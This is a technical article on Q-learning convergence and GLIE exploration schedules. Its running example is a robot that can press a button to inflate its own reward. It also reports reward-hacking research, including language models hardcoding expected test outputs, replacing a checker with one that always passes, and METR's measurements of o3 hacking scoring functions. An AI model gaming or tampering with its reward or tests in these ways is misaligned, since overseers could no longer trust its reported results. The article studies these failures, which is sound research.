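# Infinite visitation of state-action pairs and the GLIE exploration conditions

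## The setting, with an example of an agent that can press its own reward button

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. For some methods, there are proofs that the agent eventually learns the best possible way to act. These proofs make assumptions about exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best at the moment. The central assumption, infinite visitation, is that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Methods that learn the value of the agent's own behaviour, exploration included, also need the agent to explore less and less often, so that in the limit it always takes the action that looks best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, named the two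 conditions together GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

The conditions are relevant to AI safety because an agent may be able to take an action that its designers never want it to take, such as changing the program that computes its reward. Suppose that action yields more reward than the intended task. Then a proof that the agent will find the behaviour that yields the most reward also proves that it will end up taking the unwanted action, provided it explores as the proof assumes. The proof does not apply to an agent that never tries the action.

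### A workshop with a reward panel

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and rules that set the probability of each reward and each next state for every action in every state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the rules at the start and has to learn about them by acting.

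In this example, a robot can be in one of two states, the workshop or the panel. In the workshop it can work, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it where it is, or walk, which gives 0 and takes it to the panel. The panel has a button that adds to the counter recording the robot's reward. There the robot can press the button, which gives 5, or go back, which gives 0. Both actions return it to the workshop. The robot's builders want it to work, but pressing the button raises the counter without getting any work done.

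A policy is a rule for choosing actions that sets the probability of each action in each state. "Always work" and "flip a coin in both states" are both policies. Comparing policies requires a single number for each, but the plain sum of rewards over an endless run is often infinite, so later rewards are given less weight. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In the workshop γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

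Always working is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the agent instead alternates between walking to the panel and pressing the button, it receives 0 on the first step and 5 on the second, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. This cycle repeats every two steps, so each reward from pressing is worth 0.81 times the previous one, and the total is 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7. The optimal policy is therefore to keep repeating the cycle of walking to the panel and pressing the button.

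This result holds for a wide range of numbers. With the same discount factor, pressing the button is better than steady work whenever the button gives a reward of more than about 2.1. If the button gives a reward of 5, pressing is better for any discount factor above 0.25, so only a robot that discounts future reward very heavily would keep working.

### Q-values and the Bellman equation

Most of what follows concerns single choices rather than whole policies. A state-action pair is one action considered in one state, and its Q-value is the expected discounted reward of taking that action once and following a given policy from then on. When the policy afterwards is an optimal one, the value is written Q*. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

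Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action in the next state. If there are finitely many states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution, Q*. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q* in each state, without knowing anything else about its surroundings.

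In the workshop every action leads to one certain next state, so the sum over next states has only one term. Walking is worth 0 plus 0.9 times the value of pressing. Pressing is worth 5 plus 0.9 times the value of the best action in the workshop, which is walking. Solving these two equations gives 23.7 for walking and 26.3 for pressing. Working is worth 1 + 0.9 × 23.7, or 22.3, and going back is worth 0.9 × 23.7, or 21.3.

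The value for working is 22.3, higher than the 10 for always working, because it assumes the agent works for one step and then returns to the button permanently. The table compares Q* with the values of the same four actions under two other policies.

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Q if the robot otherwise works, and goes back from the panel | Q if it otherwise flips a coin | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
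| Workshop, work | 1 | workshop | 10 | 11.1 | 22.3 |
| Workshop, walk | 0 | panel | 8.1 | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Panel, press | 5 | workshop | 14 | 15.1 | 26.3 |
| Panel, back | 0 | workshop | 9 | 10.1 | 21.3 |

The column for the robot that works and goes back matters most for what follows. In it, walking to the panel (8.1) is worth less than working (10), because a robot that would turn round at the panel only wastes two steps on the trip. Only the values at the panel, which this robot never visits, show that something better exists. Pressing there is worth 14, while going back is worth 9.

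### Learning the values by acting

A learner must estimate the table's values from experience, starting from arbitrary numbers. The simplest methods are tabular, meaning they store a separate estimate for each state-action pair, here four in all, so updating one estimate does not directly change the others. In a neural network, adjusting one estimate usually shifts many others. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that global convergence guarantees are absent outside the tabular setting, so the workshop is close to a best case for the theory.

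A reward measures how good the agent's action was but gives no direct information about the actions the agent didn't take. The agent must therefore choose between the greedy action, which has the highest current estimate, and an exploratory action that looks worse but might turn out better. A common compromise is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability epsilon and the greedy action otherwise. The rule an agent uses to pick actions while it learns is called its learning policy. This rule may change over time, for example if epsilon shrinks.

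Methods also differ in which policy's value they learn. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions. An off-policy method uses the same experience to learn the value of a different policy, usually the greedy one. Suppose the robot chooses its actions by coin flip in both states for a very long time. An on-policy method such as SARSA will bring its estimate for walking to 11.3, because the robot presses the button on only half its visits to the panel. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, will bring the estimate to 23.7. When Q-learning updates the value of walking, it uses the higher of the two panel estimates, regardless of which action the robot takes there, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action the robot takes.

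Guarantees about these methods hold "with probability one", meaning that the cases where they fail have a total probability of zero. If the robot is epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1 and its greedy action is working, it walks with probability 0.05 on each step in the workshop. The chance that it has still not walked after 100 such steps is 0.95 to the power of 100, about 0.6%, and this chance shrinks towards zero as the steps continue. An endless run in which the robot never walks is conceivable, just as a coin could land heads forever, but such runs have probability zero. The guarantees put no limit on how long convergence takes, which can be far longer than anyone would run the program.

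### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Pressing the button is reward hacking, which means earning high reward without doing the intended task. More specifically, it is reward tampering, which means getting that reward by changing the process that computes or delivers it.

Papers use the two terms slightly differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses reward hacking as the umbrella term and divides it by source. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a badly specified reward function that otherwise works as built. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments that give the agent too much freedom, such as a game with a bug that lets a player skip the challenge. The paper acknowledges that this boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment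 together define the task.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts language models' reward hacks from eleven public datasets into six categories. In one example, a model has to write a program that clusters documents, which will be tested on known inputs, and it writes the expected answers into the code. This is hacking without tampering, since the test still runs as intended. In another example, a model working on a number puzzle can edit the file that holds the checking function, and it tampers with the reward by replacing that function with one that always reports a pass. The paper puts changes to the test runner or its time limit in a separate category, "environment exploitation", although one could argue that the test runner is part of what computes the reward. On the broader definition used here, such a change counts as tampering whenever it alters how the reward comes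 about.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* holds that a better reward model can in principle fix reward gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model itself. In the workshop example, a reward of more than about 2.4 for each step of work would keep the robot at its bench, but only because the button gives a fixed reward of 5. If the button could write any number into the counter, no reward for work would be high enough.

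*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two rewards that the standard model treats as one. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task, and the observed reward is the one the agent receives. Always working is worth 10 by either measure, while the trip to the button is worth 0 in intended reward and 23.7 in observed reward. A learner has access only to the observed reward, so convergence theorems are about observed reward too. In the mathematics, "press" is an action with a reward of 5, and nothing marks it as illegitimate.

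Everitt and colleagues also divide tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with the information that function receives about the world. They include interference with the function's output in the first kind, so the workshop button belongs there. Most of their examples are hypothetical, such as an agent that replaces a wireless update from its manufacturer with one that always gives maximal reward. A real example comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. They kept pressing it to the point of forgetting to eat and sleep.

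### What the robot would have to do first

Tabular Q-learning converges to Q* with probability one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate. The first condition requires that the agent can keep returning to every state, so Singh and colleagues assume a communicating environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The workshop meets this assumption because walking leads to the panel and both actions at the panel lead back.

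By the theorem, a Q-learning robot that meets the conditions ends up valuing walking to the panel at 23.7 and working at 22.3, so it tampers when it acts on those values. But to learn them, it must repeatedly walk to the panel and press the button. If it has settled into working, it must do this while its estimates still favour working.

In a two-state workshop, a few random actions are enough to start this. Exploration is harder in larger settings. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a robot in a dangerous place will meet some bad outcomes simply because it explores. A language model has more possible responses than it could ever sample, and it begins reinforcement learning with strong habits from its earlier training on text.

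Reward hacking does happen in such models, though how often varies widely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives figures for o3, an OpenAI model that the evaluation group tested before its release. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a large set of software tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it eventually hacked in every run. Overall, hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. Harder tasks, or differences in the software around the model, could also explain the gap. These runs record what a finished model did under test, not what it tried during training, so they leave the workshop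 question open for real systems. The theorem's conclusion that the learner ends up pressing the button depends on the learner continuing to try it during training, and it is not obvious that the agents people train do this.

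## What Q-learning loses when an action is tried only finitely often

Q-learning changes one entry of its table at a time. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates its estimate for that pair:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b))

The expression in the last bracket is the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that currently looks best in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target.

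Christopher Watkins introduced the method in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The abstract promises a proof that it works, which Watkins, in *Turing Award 2025*, remembers as a sketch. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the proof in full. Every estimate converges to Q* with probability one under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the learner is tabular.
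- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1. (The proof extends to undiscounted problems in which the agent is certain to end up in a final state.)
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, counted separately for each pair, meet this condition.

Two later papers tied the result to stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy measurements. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, require only that rewards have finite variance, not that they be bounded. Tsitsiklis also lets the choice of the next action depend on past experience, which the 1992 proof implicitly ruled out. The workshop robot needs this extension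 because it picks actions using its own estimates. Most real learners need it too, since practical Q-learning almost always uses a learning policy that changes over time, according to *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025). Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has verified a version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

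### Why the estimates converge

One of the proof's two ingredients is that the targets are, on average, closer to the true values than the estimates used to compute them. Suppose every estimate in the table is within 10 of its value in Q*. The highest estimate in any state is then within 10 of the highest true value there, and averaging over possible next states cannot make the error larger. The target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so with γ at 0.9 the average target is within 9 of the true value. A mapping that shrinks errors in this way is a contraction.

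The other ingredient is averaging out the randomness in the targets. A single target depends on the sampled reward and next state, so it can be far from its average. These deviations have mean zero given everything that came before, and shrinking step sizes average them out. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate is the mean of all the targets so far.

Tsitsiklis proves convergence by shrinking a bound on the errors in stages. Suppose that from some time onwards no estimate is off by more than D. Eventually the averaged noise is negligible and the old estimates have lost nearly all their weight, so every error is at most slightly more than γD. That becomes the new bound, and the argument repeats. Each stage multiplies the bound by a factor below 1, so the errors go to zero. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still proves convergence from the same step-size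 conditions.

### Where the visits come in

Watkins and Dayan call infinite visitation the most important condition. The list above includes it only implicitly, by requiring each pair's step sizes to add up to infinity. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Model-Free RL*, makes this explicit by giving every pair a step size at every moment and setting it to zero whenever the agent is not taking that action in that state. No step size exceeds 1, so a pair with 20 visits has a total of at most 20, and the total can be infinite only if the pair is visited infinitely often.

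Infinitely many visits do not guarantee that the step sizes sum to infinity. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on sum to only 1. An estimate's arbitrary starting value keeps a weight equal to the product of all the factors (1 − α), and here that product never falls below about 0.29, so the learner never fully discards its initial guess.

Watkins and Dayan's proof also shows the role of the starting values. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. To replay an action in a given state, the player goes down through the deck looking for cards that record that action in that state. At each match, the player flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, using the card on heads and continuing to look on tails. If the player reaches the bottom card, they receive the starting value written there and the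 game ends. The learner's current estimates are exactly the optimal values of this card game. If the agent keeps trying an action, and that action's step sizes sum to infinity, the chance of reaching the bottom from the top of the deck goes to zero and the game comes to resemble the real environment. An action that the agent never tries has no cards, so its value in the game is always its starting value.

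Watkins and Dayan hold that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a condition weaker than infinite visitation. In the workshop example, a robot that never presses the button has the same experience whether the button gives 5 or nothing. It should press in the first case and work in the second, so no way of processing that experience is right in both. If the rewards are random, a few presses are not enough either, because different buttons can produce the same short record. This limit applies to guarantees across all environments, and in a particular environment a learner may find the optimal policy with far less exploration.

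### What happens to the remaining entries

Suppose now that the agent tries some pairs infinitely often and others only finitely often. After the last visit to a pair of the second kind, its estimate never changes again. Write c(s, a) for the value at which it freezes. The other estimates still converge, but to the solution of a different equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b), if the agent tries the pair infinitely often

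Q(s, a) = c(s, a), if it does not

This follows from the same proof. Holding some entries constant cannot enlarge the differences between the others, so the equation still describes a contraction and has exactly one solution. The last visit comes at a random time, but one can apply the theorem separately to each possible combination of last-visit time and set of frozen pairs. There are countably many combinations, so the exceptions have total probability zero.

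In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove that Q-learning on a fixed record of past experience converges to the optimal values of an altered environment. In that environment, each recorded action leads to next states with the same frequencies as in the record, and an action missing from the record ends the run with a reward equal to its initial value estimate. That final reward has the same role as the bottom card in the 1992 proof.

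A robot that never presses the button shows the effect of a frozen value. It flips a coin to choose between working and walking, and it always goes back from the panel, so it tries the other three state-action pairs infinitely often. The table shows where its estimates settle for three starting values of its estimate for pressing the button.

| State and action | Press frozen at 0 | Press frozen at 14 | Press frozen at 50 | Q* |
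|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, work | 10 | 12.3 | 41.5 | 22.3 |
| Workshop, walk | 8.1 | 12.6 | 45 | 23.7 |
| Panel, press | 0 | 14 | 50 | 26.3 |
| Panel, back | 9 | 11.3 | 40.5 | 21.3 |

Freezing the entry at 50 roughly doubles the other three values, even though the robot has tried all three actions infinitely often and its experience of them is accurate. The error spreads to walking because walking leads to the panel, and then to working and going back because both lead to the workshop, where the robot can choose to walk. If every frozen entry is off by at most δ, every other entry ends up off by at most γδ. Here pressing is off by 23.7 and walking by 21.3, which is 0.9 times as much.

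If the value of pressing the button is frozen at 0, working looks better than walking and going back looks better than pressing, so a robot acting on these estimates would stay at its bench. Apart from the entry for pressing, the estimates match the values from the first section for a robot that works and goes back. A frozen value that is too low does not always have this effect. At 14, barely half the true value, walking and pressing still look best, and in this example any frozen value above about 11.1 is enough.

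### Which errors correct themselves

An agent that acts on its own estimates will usually discover when a value is too high, because the high value leads it to try the action. Some methods deliberately set initial values high for this reason. Nothing comparable corrects a value that is too low, because the low value keeps the agent from trying the action.

An agent can correct an overestimated value only if it is free to try the action. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a learner restricted to a fixed record can never collect the experience needed to correct an overestimate. The same problem arises in a live run if a guard blocks every button press but the learner's table keeps an entry for pressing. With that entry at 50, a greedy robot would walk to the panel, fail to press the button, turn back and set off again, earning no reward.

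Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with DDPG, a method that uses neural networks, on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents at once for a million steps on identical experience, all of it generated by one of them. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. In another test, an agent trained on a record of expert behaviour soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken. The problem is worse with a network than with a table because an untried action's estimate drifts instead of staying fixed, and there is no data to correct it.

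### A greedy robot that never walks

Let the workshop robot now start with zeros in all four entries and always take the greedy action. At first working and walking are tied at 0. Suppose the robot works. Its estimate for working rises above 0 while the one for walking stays there, so it works again, and goes on working forever. The other three entries remain at 0, and the estimate for working converges to 10, the value of always working, when the best available value is 23.7. (With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, even this convergence is very slow: after a million steps the estimate is still only about 7.7.)

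Later experience cannot correct the robot's behavior, because the error is in its estimate for walking, which it never updates. Its estimate for working correctly gives the return from always working, and every further step confirms it.

If the robot breaks ties by flipping a coin, it might walk first and press the button, but the value of walking stays at 0 after that first trip, because both panel entries were still 0 when the robot updated it. Back in the workshop it faces another tie, and if it chooses to work this time, it keeps working forever despite having pressed the button. Overall, the robot ends up working forever with probability 5/6 and pressing the button forever with probability 1/6. In the second case its behaviour is optimal, even though its entries for working and going back stay at 0, far below their true values of 22.3 and 21.3. Infinite visitation brings every estimate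 to Q*, but for optimal behaviour it is enough that the frozen entries leave the best action ranked highest.

### How many tries would have been enough

A robot can also get stuck after several presses. Suppose its estimate for working has settled at 10 and something makes it take an occasional trip to the panel, where it presses the button. It uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so its estimate for walking is the mean of the targets so far. On the first trip the target for walking is 0, and the estimate for pressing then becomes 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 14. On every later trip the target for walking is 0.9 × 14, or 12.6. The estimate for walking is therefore 9.45 after four trips and 10.08 after five. If the trips stop after the fourth, the greedy robot never goes back to the button, even though its estimate for pressing is 14, whereas after a fifth trip it never works again.

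The delay arises because Q-learning passes information back only when the agent repeats the step that leads to it. Tsitsiklis remarks that the method wastes experience in the sense that it uses each piece only once. Watkins and Dayan suggest that the agent could keep its records and learn from them again. Because nothing in the workshop is random, one trip to the panel is then enough, with endless replays, to bring the values of working, walking and pressing to Q*.

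In a random environment, replaying old experience is no substitute for new tries. Watkins and Dayan note that endless replay leads to the best behaviour for the observed sample, which may differ from the best for the environment. Suppose the button gives 50 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so that it still averages 5 and Q* is unchanged. A robot that has pressed it once has a 90% chance of having received nothing. Replaying that failed press gives pressing a value of 9 and walking a value of 8.1, so the robot stays at its bench.

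### Szepesvari's weaker condition

In the doctoral thesis *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, Szepesvari (1998) studies Q-learning both with and without infinite visitation, which he calls the "sufficient exploration" condition. An agent in a communicating environment can meet the condition by choosing all its actions at random, but then it never behaves well. If it always takes the action that looks best, then in some environments, including the workshop, neither its estimates nor its behaviour becomes optimal.

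Szepesvari remarks that without any condition on the learning policy, the estimates still converge, but to a random limit with no simple relation to Q*. This agrees with the frozen-entry equation, whose constants depend on what happened before the agent stopped trying each action. The greedy robot's two possible endings are two such limits. The bound of γδ connects the limit to Q*, but the agent cannot compute that bound without knowing how wrong its frozen entries are.

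Szepesvari proposes a "weak" version of the full condition: in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it tries every action infinitely often. This is also the exploration half of GLIE. Under it, the estimates converge to Q* in all the states that the agent keeps visiting. An agent that keeps trying every action in a set of states will, with probability one, also keep reaching every state those actions can lead to. The states it visits infinitely often therefore form a closed set, and estimates outside the set that have stopped updating cannot affect the values within it. For instance, if a robot broke its only door to the panel on an early trip, it could still learn the correct values for the states in the workshop.

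The greedy robot at its bench fails even the weak condition because it returns to the workshop on every step and never walks to the panel. To meet the condition, it would have to make infinitely many trips to the panel, though they could become increasingly rare.

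## Choosing an exploration schedule that meets the GLIE conditions

The infinite exploration condition in GLIE is Szepesvari's weak condition, which requires the agent to try every action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often. This condition does not limit how much the agent explores. Singh and colleagues add a second condition, that with probability one the learning policy becomes greedy in the limit with respect to the current value estimates.

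Q-learning's estimates converge under infinite exploration alone, but the tutorial slides *Reinforcement Learning 3* (2019) point out that the agent behaves optimally only if it also becomes greedy. The probability of exploring therefore has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action. An exploration schedule sets how fast this probability shrinks.

### When small probabilities add up to infinitely many tries

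Suppose the agent returns to a state infinitely often, and let pₙ be the probability that it takes a certain action on its nth visit. If the choices were independent, the Borel-Cantelli lemma would imply that, with probability one, the agent takes the action infinitely often if these probabilities sum to infinity, and only finitely often if their sum is finite.

If the sum of the probabilities is finite, the agent has zero probability of trying the action infinitely often, because the sum is the expected number of tries. If the sum is infinite, the chance of missing the action on every visit from N to M is (1 − p_N) × … × (1 − p_M). This is at most e^−(p_N + … + p_M), which goes to zero as M grows. So whatever N is, the agent will take the action on visit N or later.

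A learner's choices are not independent. If the robot presses the button on one visit to the panel, its estimate for pressing changes, and so does the probability that it presses on the next visit. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, which has the same conclusion but makes each probability conditional on everything that happened before. If a schedule guarantees a minimum probability on each visit, whatever the history, the product argument still works with those minimums in place of the p's. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses the extended lemma to prove that a learner that adjusts its action probabilities directly tries at least two actions infinitely often.

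By the lemma, whether an agent keeps taking an action forever depends on whether the action's probabilities, summed over visits to the state, grow without limit. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, although very slowly, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. So an agent that takes an action with probability 1/i on its i-th visit to a state keeps taking it forever, and one that takes it with probability 1/i² eventually stops.

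So far this covers only states the agent keeps returning to. Singh and colleagues extend it to all states by assuming that the environment is communicating. As the previous section explained, the states that the agent keeps visiting form a closed set, which none of its actions can lead out of. In a communicating environment, the only closed set contains every state, so the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often.

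Without the assumption, no exploration schedule can ensure that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Cesa-Bianchi gives an example with two states and one action, where the agent eventually enters a state it can never leave.

### Two schedules that work

Singh and colleagues verify that one schedule for epsilon-greedy and one for Boltzmann exploration meet the GLIE conditions. Later papers often assume GLIE and refer readers to these schedules, as *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

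The epsilon-greedy schedule is ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to the current state so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. A random choice among m actions picks each with probability 1/m, so every action has a probability of at least c/(m n(s)). Over infinitely many visits to the state, these minimums add up to c/m times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. By the lemma and the argument about communicating environments, the agent tries every pair infinitely often. Therefore n(s) grows without limit in every state, so epsilon goes to zero and the policy becomes greedy. The upper limit on c only keeps epsilon below 1, so the same proof works for any positive c if epsilon is capped at 1.

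Boltzmann exploration gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), so actions with higher estimates are more likely. With β at 0 the choice is uniformly random, and with a very large β it is almost greedy. Singh and colleagues set

β = ln n(s) / C(s)

where C(s) is the difference between the highest and the lowest current estimate in the state. The lowest-ranked action then has a weight of e^(−ln n(s)), or 1/n(s), relative to the best one. None of the m actions has a larger weight than the best, so even the lowest-ranked has a probability of at least 1/(m n(s)), and the sum is again infinite. If rewards are bounded, the estimates are too, so C(s) stays below some limit while ln n(s) does not. This makes β go to infinity and the policy greedy.

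With two actions, as in each state of the workshop, the worse action has a probability of exactly 1/(n(s) + 1), however large the difference between the estimates. With three or more, the actions between the best and the worst are chosen more often than the worst. For example, after a million visits to a state, an action whose shortfall from the best is a tenth of the worst action's still has a weight of about 0.25. If the state has only these three actions, the agent chooses the middle one about 20% of the time.

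The constant factor matters more in this schedule than in c/n(s). In a state with two actions, doubling β changes the probability of choosing the worse action from 1/(n(s) + 1) to 1/(n(s)² + 1). The new probabilities have a finite sum over visits, so the agent eventually stops exploring in that state.

### Schedules that never become greedy, or stop exploring

A constant epsilon gives infinite exploration but not greediness in the limit. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) notes that its own algorithm's estimates converge while the policy the agent follows stays short of optimal. In the workshop, a robot that knows Q* but keeps epsilon at 0.1 earns a discounted reward of about 22.2 instead of 23.7. A schedule that decays to a floor, such as 0.01, also never becomes greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues note that such persistent exploration has the advantage that the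 agent never loses its ability to adapt.

Exploration can end too early for a Q-learning robot that starts with the estimates from the previous section's table, where the estimate for pressing is frozen at 0. Q-learning's updates don't change any of the four estimates until the robot presses the button, so working and going back stay greedy until then.

Suppose this robot starts in the workshop with ε = 1/t², where t counts all its steps. Until it leaves the workshop, it walks at step t with probability 1/(2t²). These probabilities add up to only 0.82, and there is a 36% chance that the robot never walks.

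This run shows that GLIE requires more than an epsilon that stays positive and goes to zero. Some teaching material argues that these two properties suffice. Painter and Brunskill (2018), in *Model Free Control*, infer infinite exploration from epsilon always being above zero. Cesa-Bianchi similarly claims that in communicating environments, any learning policy that always gives every action a positive probability will try every state-action pair infinitely often, even if the policy changes over time. This is true of a fixed policy, because its smallest action probability is a fixed positive number, but the robot with ε = 1/t² is a counterexample for changing policies. Cesa-Bianchi's convergence theorem for SARSA is unaffected because it uses 1/n(s). Rawat avoids the mistake by listing infinite visitation and a vanishing epsilon as separate requirements.

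### One counter for all states

A more common mistake concerns what the schedule counts. Painter and Brunskill give ε = 1/k as an example of a GLIE schedule, where k is the number of the current episode (a run that ends and starts again). Chi (2023), in *Online RL*, and David Silver's widely reused lecture *Model-Free Control* give the same example. Online notes on a DeepMind and UCL lecture, also titled *Model-free Control*, use 1/t, where t is the number of time steps elapsed.

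These values of epsilon add up to infinity, so the agent makes infinitely many exploratory choices in total. But the lemma requires the sum over the visits to each state to be infinite.

In the workshop, the robot described above presses the button only if it makes two exploratory choices in a row. With ε = 1/t, it walks at step t with probability at most 1/(2t) and presses at the next step with probability 1/(2(t + 1)). The probability of both is at most 1/(4t(t + 1)). These bounds sum to 1/4 over all t, because 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … equals 1. The probability that a run never includes a press is therefore at least 3/4, however long the run lasts.

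In those runs the robot still walks to the panel infinitely often, because the probabilities of walking have an infinite sum. Yet it never tries one of the actions there, so the schedule violates even the weak form of infinite exploration.

This happens because the step counter keeps increasing while the robot is away from the panel. The number of trips to the panel grows logarithmically with time, so the tenth trip typically comes after several hundred million steps, when epsilon is about two in a billion. If the panel had its own visit counter, epsilon would be c/10 on that trip.

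Basing the schedule on the episode count does not solve the problem. If every episode starts in the workshop and lasts two steps, and the greedy actions are working and going back, the probability of a press in episode k is 1/(4k²), so the expected number of presses over all episodes is about 0.41.

A single counter works if there is only one state, because the number of steps then equals the number of visits. The rule 1/k is also valid if every episode has at least some fixed chance of passing through each state without exploration, for instance because episodes start in random states. The slides and notes state the rule without any such restriction.

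The error also appears in a published proof. *BlinkBud* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earbud with a camera that warns pedestrians of vehicles approaching from behind. To save power, the earbud uses SARSA to decide at each step whether to take a picture. Epsilon is ε₀/(1 + ηt), where t is a single counter shared by all states. To prove that the strategy converges to the optimal policy, the paper argues that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often because the sum of epsilon over all time steps is infinite.

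That conclusion does not follow, because the state includes the time since the last picture. If taking a picture always looks best, the system reaches "three steps without a picture" only after three exploratory choices in a row, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/t³. This gap affects the theorem but doesn't change the detection accuracy that Li and colleagues measured.

*Reinforcement Learning 3* recommends a separate epsilon for each state as "more practical". For schedules that shrink as fast as 1/n, the proof also depends on having one.

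Where separate counters are impractical, a single counter can still satisfy GLIE if epsilon shrinks more slowly. Let d be the largest number of steps the agent may need to reach and try any pair, counting the try itself. Within any d steps, the chance of making the right choices is at least proportional to ε^d, so the agent tries every pair infinitely often if the sum of ε^d over time is infinite. In the workshop, d is 2, and ε = 1/√t is slow enough. In a communicating environment with N states, d is at most N, so ε = 1/t^(1/N) always works. The schedule ε = 1/ln t also works and doesn't require knowing N.

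The table compares the schedules on the workshop example. The expected numbers of presses assume that working and going back stay greedy throughout.

| Schedule | Expected presses in a million steps | Do presses continue forever? | Greedy in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2,400 | yes | no |
| ε = 1/t² | 0.07 | no | yes |
| ε = 1/t | 0.22 | no | yes |
| ε = 1/√t | 3.3 | yes | yes |
| ε = 0.5/n(s) | 0.47 | yes | yes |
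| Boltzmann, β = ln n(s)/C(s) | 2.2 | yes | yes |

### How slow a valid schedule is

With ε = 0.5/n(s), which Singh and colleagues prove valid, the robot's expected number of button presses in a million steps is less than one. With the invalid 1/t schedule, the expected number is 0.22, so a run of that length would hardly reveal which of the two schedules the robot was using. A constant ε of 0.1, which is not GLIE, produces thousands of times as many presses as either.

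The numbers are low because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly. On its n-th visit to the workshop, the robot walks with probability 0.25/n, so a million visits produce about 3.6 walks on average. On its k-th visit to the panel, it presses with probability 0.25/k, which gives an expected 0.47 presses over those few trips. After a trillion visits to the workshop, which would take about 32 years at a thousand steps per second, the expected totals are still only about 7 walks and 0.63 presses.

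The robot has a 60% chance of not having pressed the button after a million visits to the workshop, and about a 50% chance after a trillion. It eventually presses the button with probability one, but the average wait for the first press is infinite. Even the average wait for the first walk is infinite, because the chance of not having walked after n visits shrinks only about as fast as 1 divided by the fourth root of n.

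A larger c makes the robot explore much more. With c at 1,000 and epsilon capped at 1, the robot chooses at random on its first 1,000 visits to each state. A million visits to the workshop then lead to about 4,000 walks and 1,200 presses if working and going back remain the greedy actions. The schedule is as valid as with c at 0.5, but the robot earns less while choosing at random.

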